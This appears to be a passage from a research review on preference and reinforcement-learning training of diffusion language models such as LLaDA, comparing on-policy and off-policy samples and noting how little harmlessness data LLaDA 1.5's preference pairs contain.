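Han and colleagues' protein-design experiments come closest to testing preference training on a diffusion model's own samples. SDPO scored 1.12 on predicted stability with a fixed set of samples and 1.40 when it also drew new samples as the model changed. This suggests that fresh samples help, but a numerical stability score is very different from a judgement of a chatbot's answer.

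GRPO always trains on new answers from a recent copy of the model, but a checker usually scores them, so its success on math and puzzles does not show how much the new answers help apart from the reliable reward. To isolate the effect of new answers in preference training, one could have LLaDA write two answers to each UltraFeedback prompt, have one judge label both the new and the original pairs, and run VRPO separately on equal numbers of each. If the new pairs worked better, the source of the answers would be the likely reason.

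Ma and colleagues classify 21 of their 30 methods as on-policy, six as off-policy and two as both. The remaining method guides generation without further training. They label DMPO "off-policy" even though it reweights answers from an older copy of the model being trained, so the label does not always mean that another model wrote the answers.

Reinforcement learning can also use text that the model being trained did not generate. ERILS adds high-reward answers from a stronger model to those that the diffusion model generates. IGPO inserts parts of a correct solution into the masked answer, and the model fills in the rest. This helps when every answer in a group would otherwise be wrong, leaving GRPO with no differences in reward to learn from. A masked diffusion model can write text on both sides of such a hint, whereas an autoregressive model can ordinarily only continue from a hint at the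 start of the answer.

### Data on harmlessness

The preference pairs for LLaDA 1.5 include what Zhu and colleagues call a small portion of safety and other tasks, but none of the model's nine benchmarks tests whether it refuses harmful requests. The named categories make up 98% of the pairs, which leaves about 7,000 for safety and everything else. UltraFeedback's four ratings do not include harmlessness, and *Helpful or Safe?* points out that the dataset's binary labels must still favor one response when helpfulness and safety conflict. The ELBO-KTO paper mentions signals from safety filters as a possible source of unpaired labels, but its experiments used general preference data. TIB also lists Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness datasets as a resource for preference optimization, so suitable pairs already exist. Training LLaDA on the harmlessness portion with VRPO, then measuring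 both harmful answers and unnecessary refusals, would directly test the effect of safety data.
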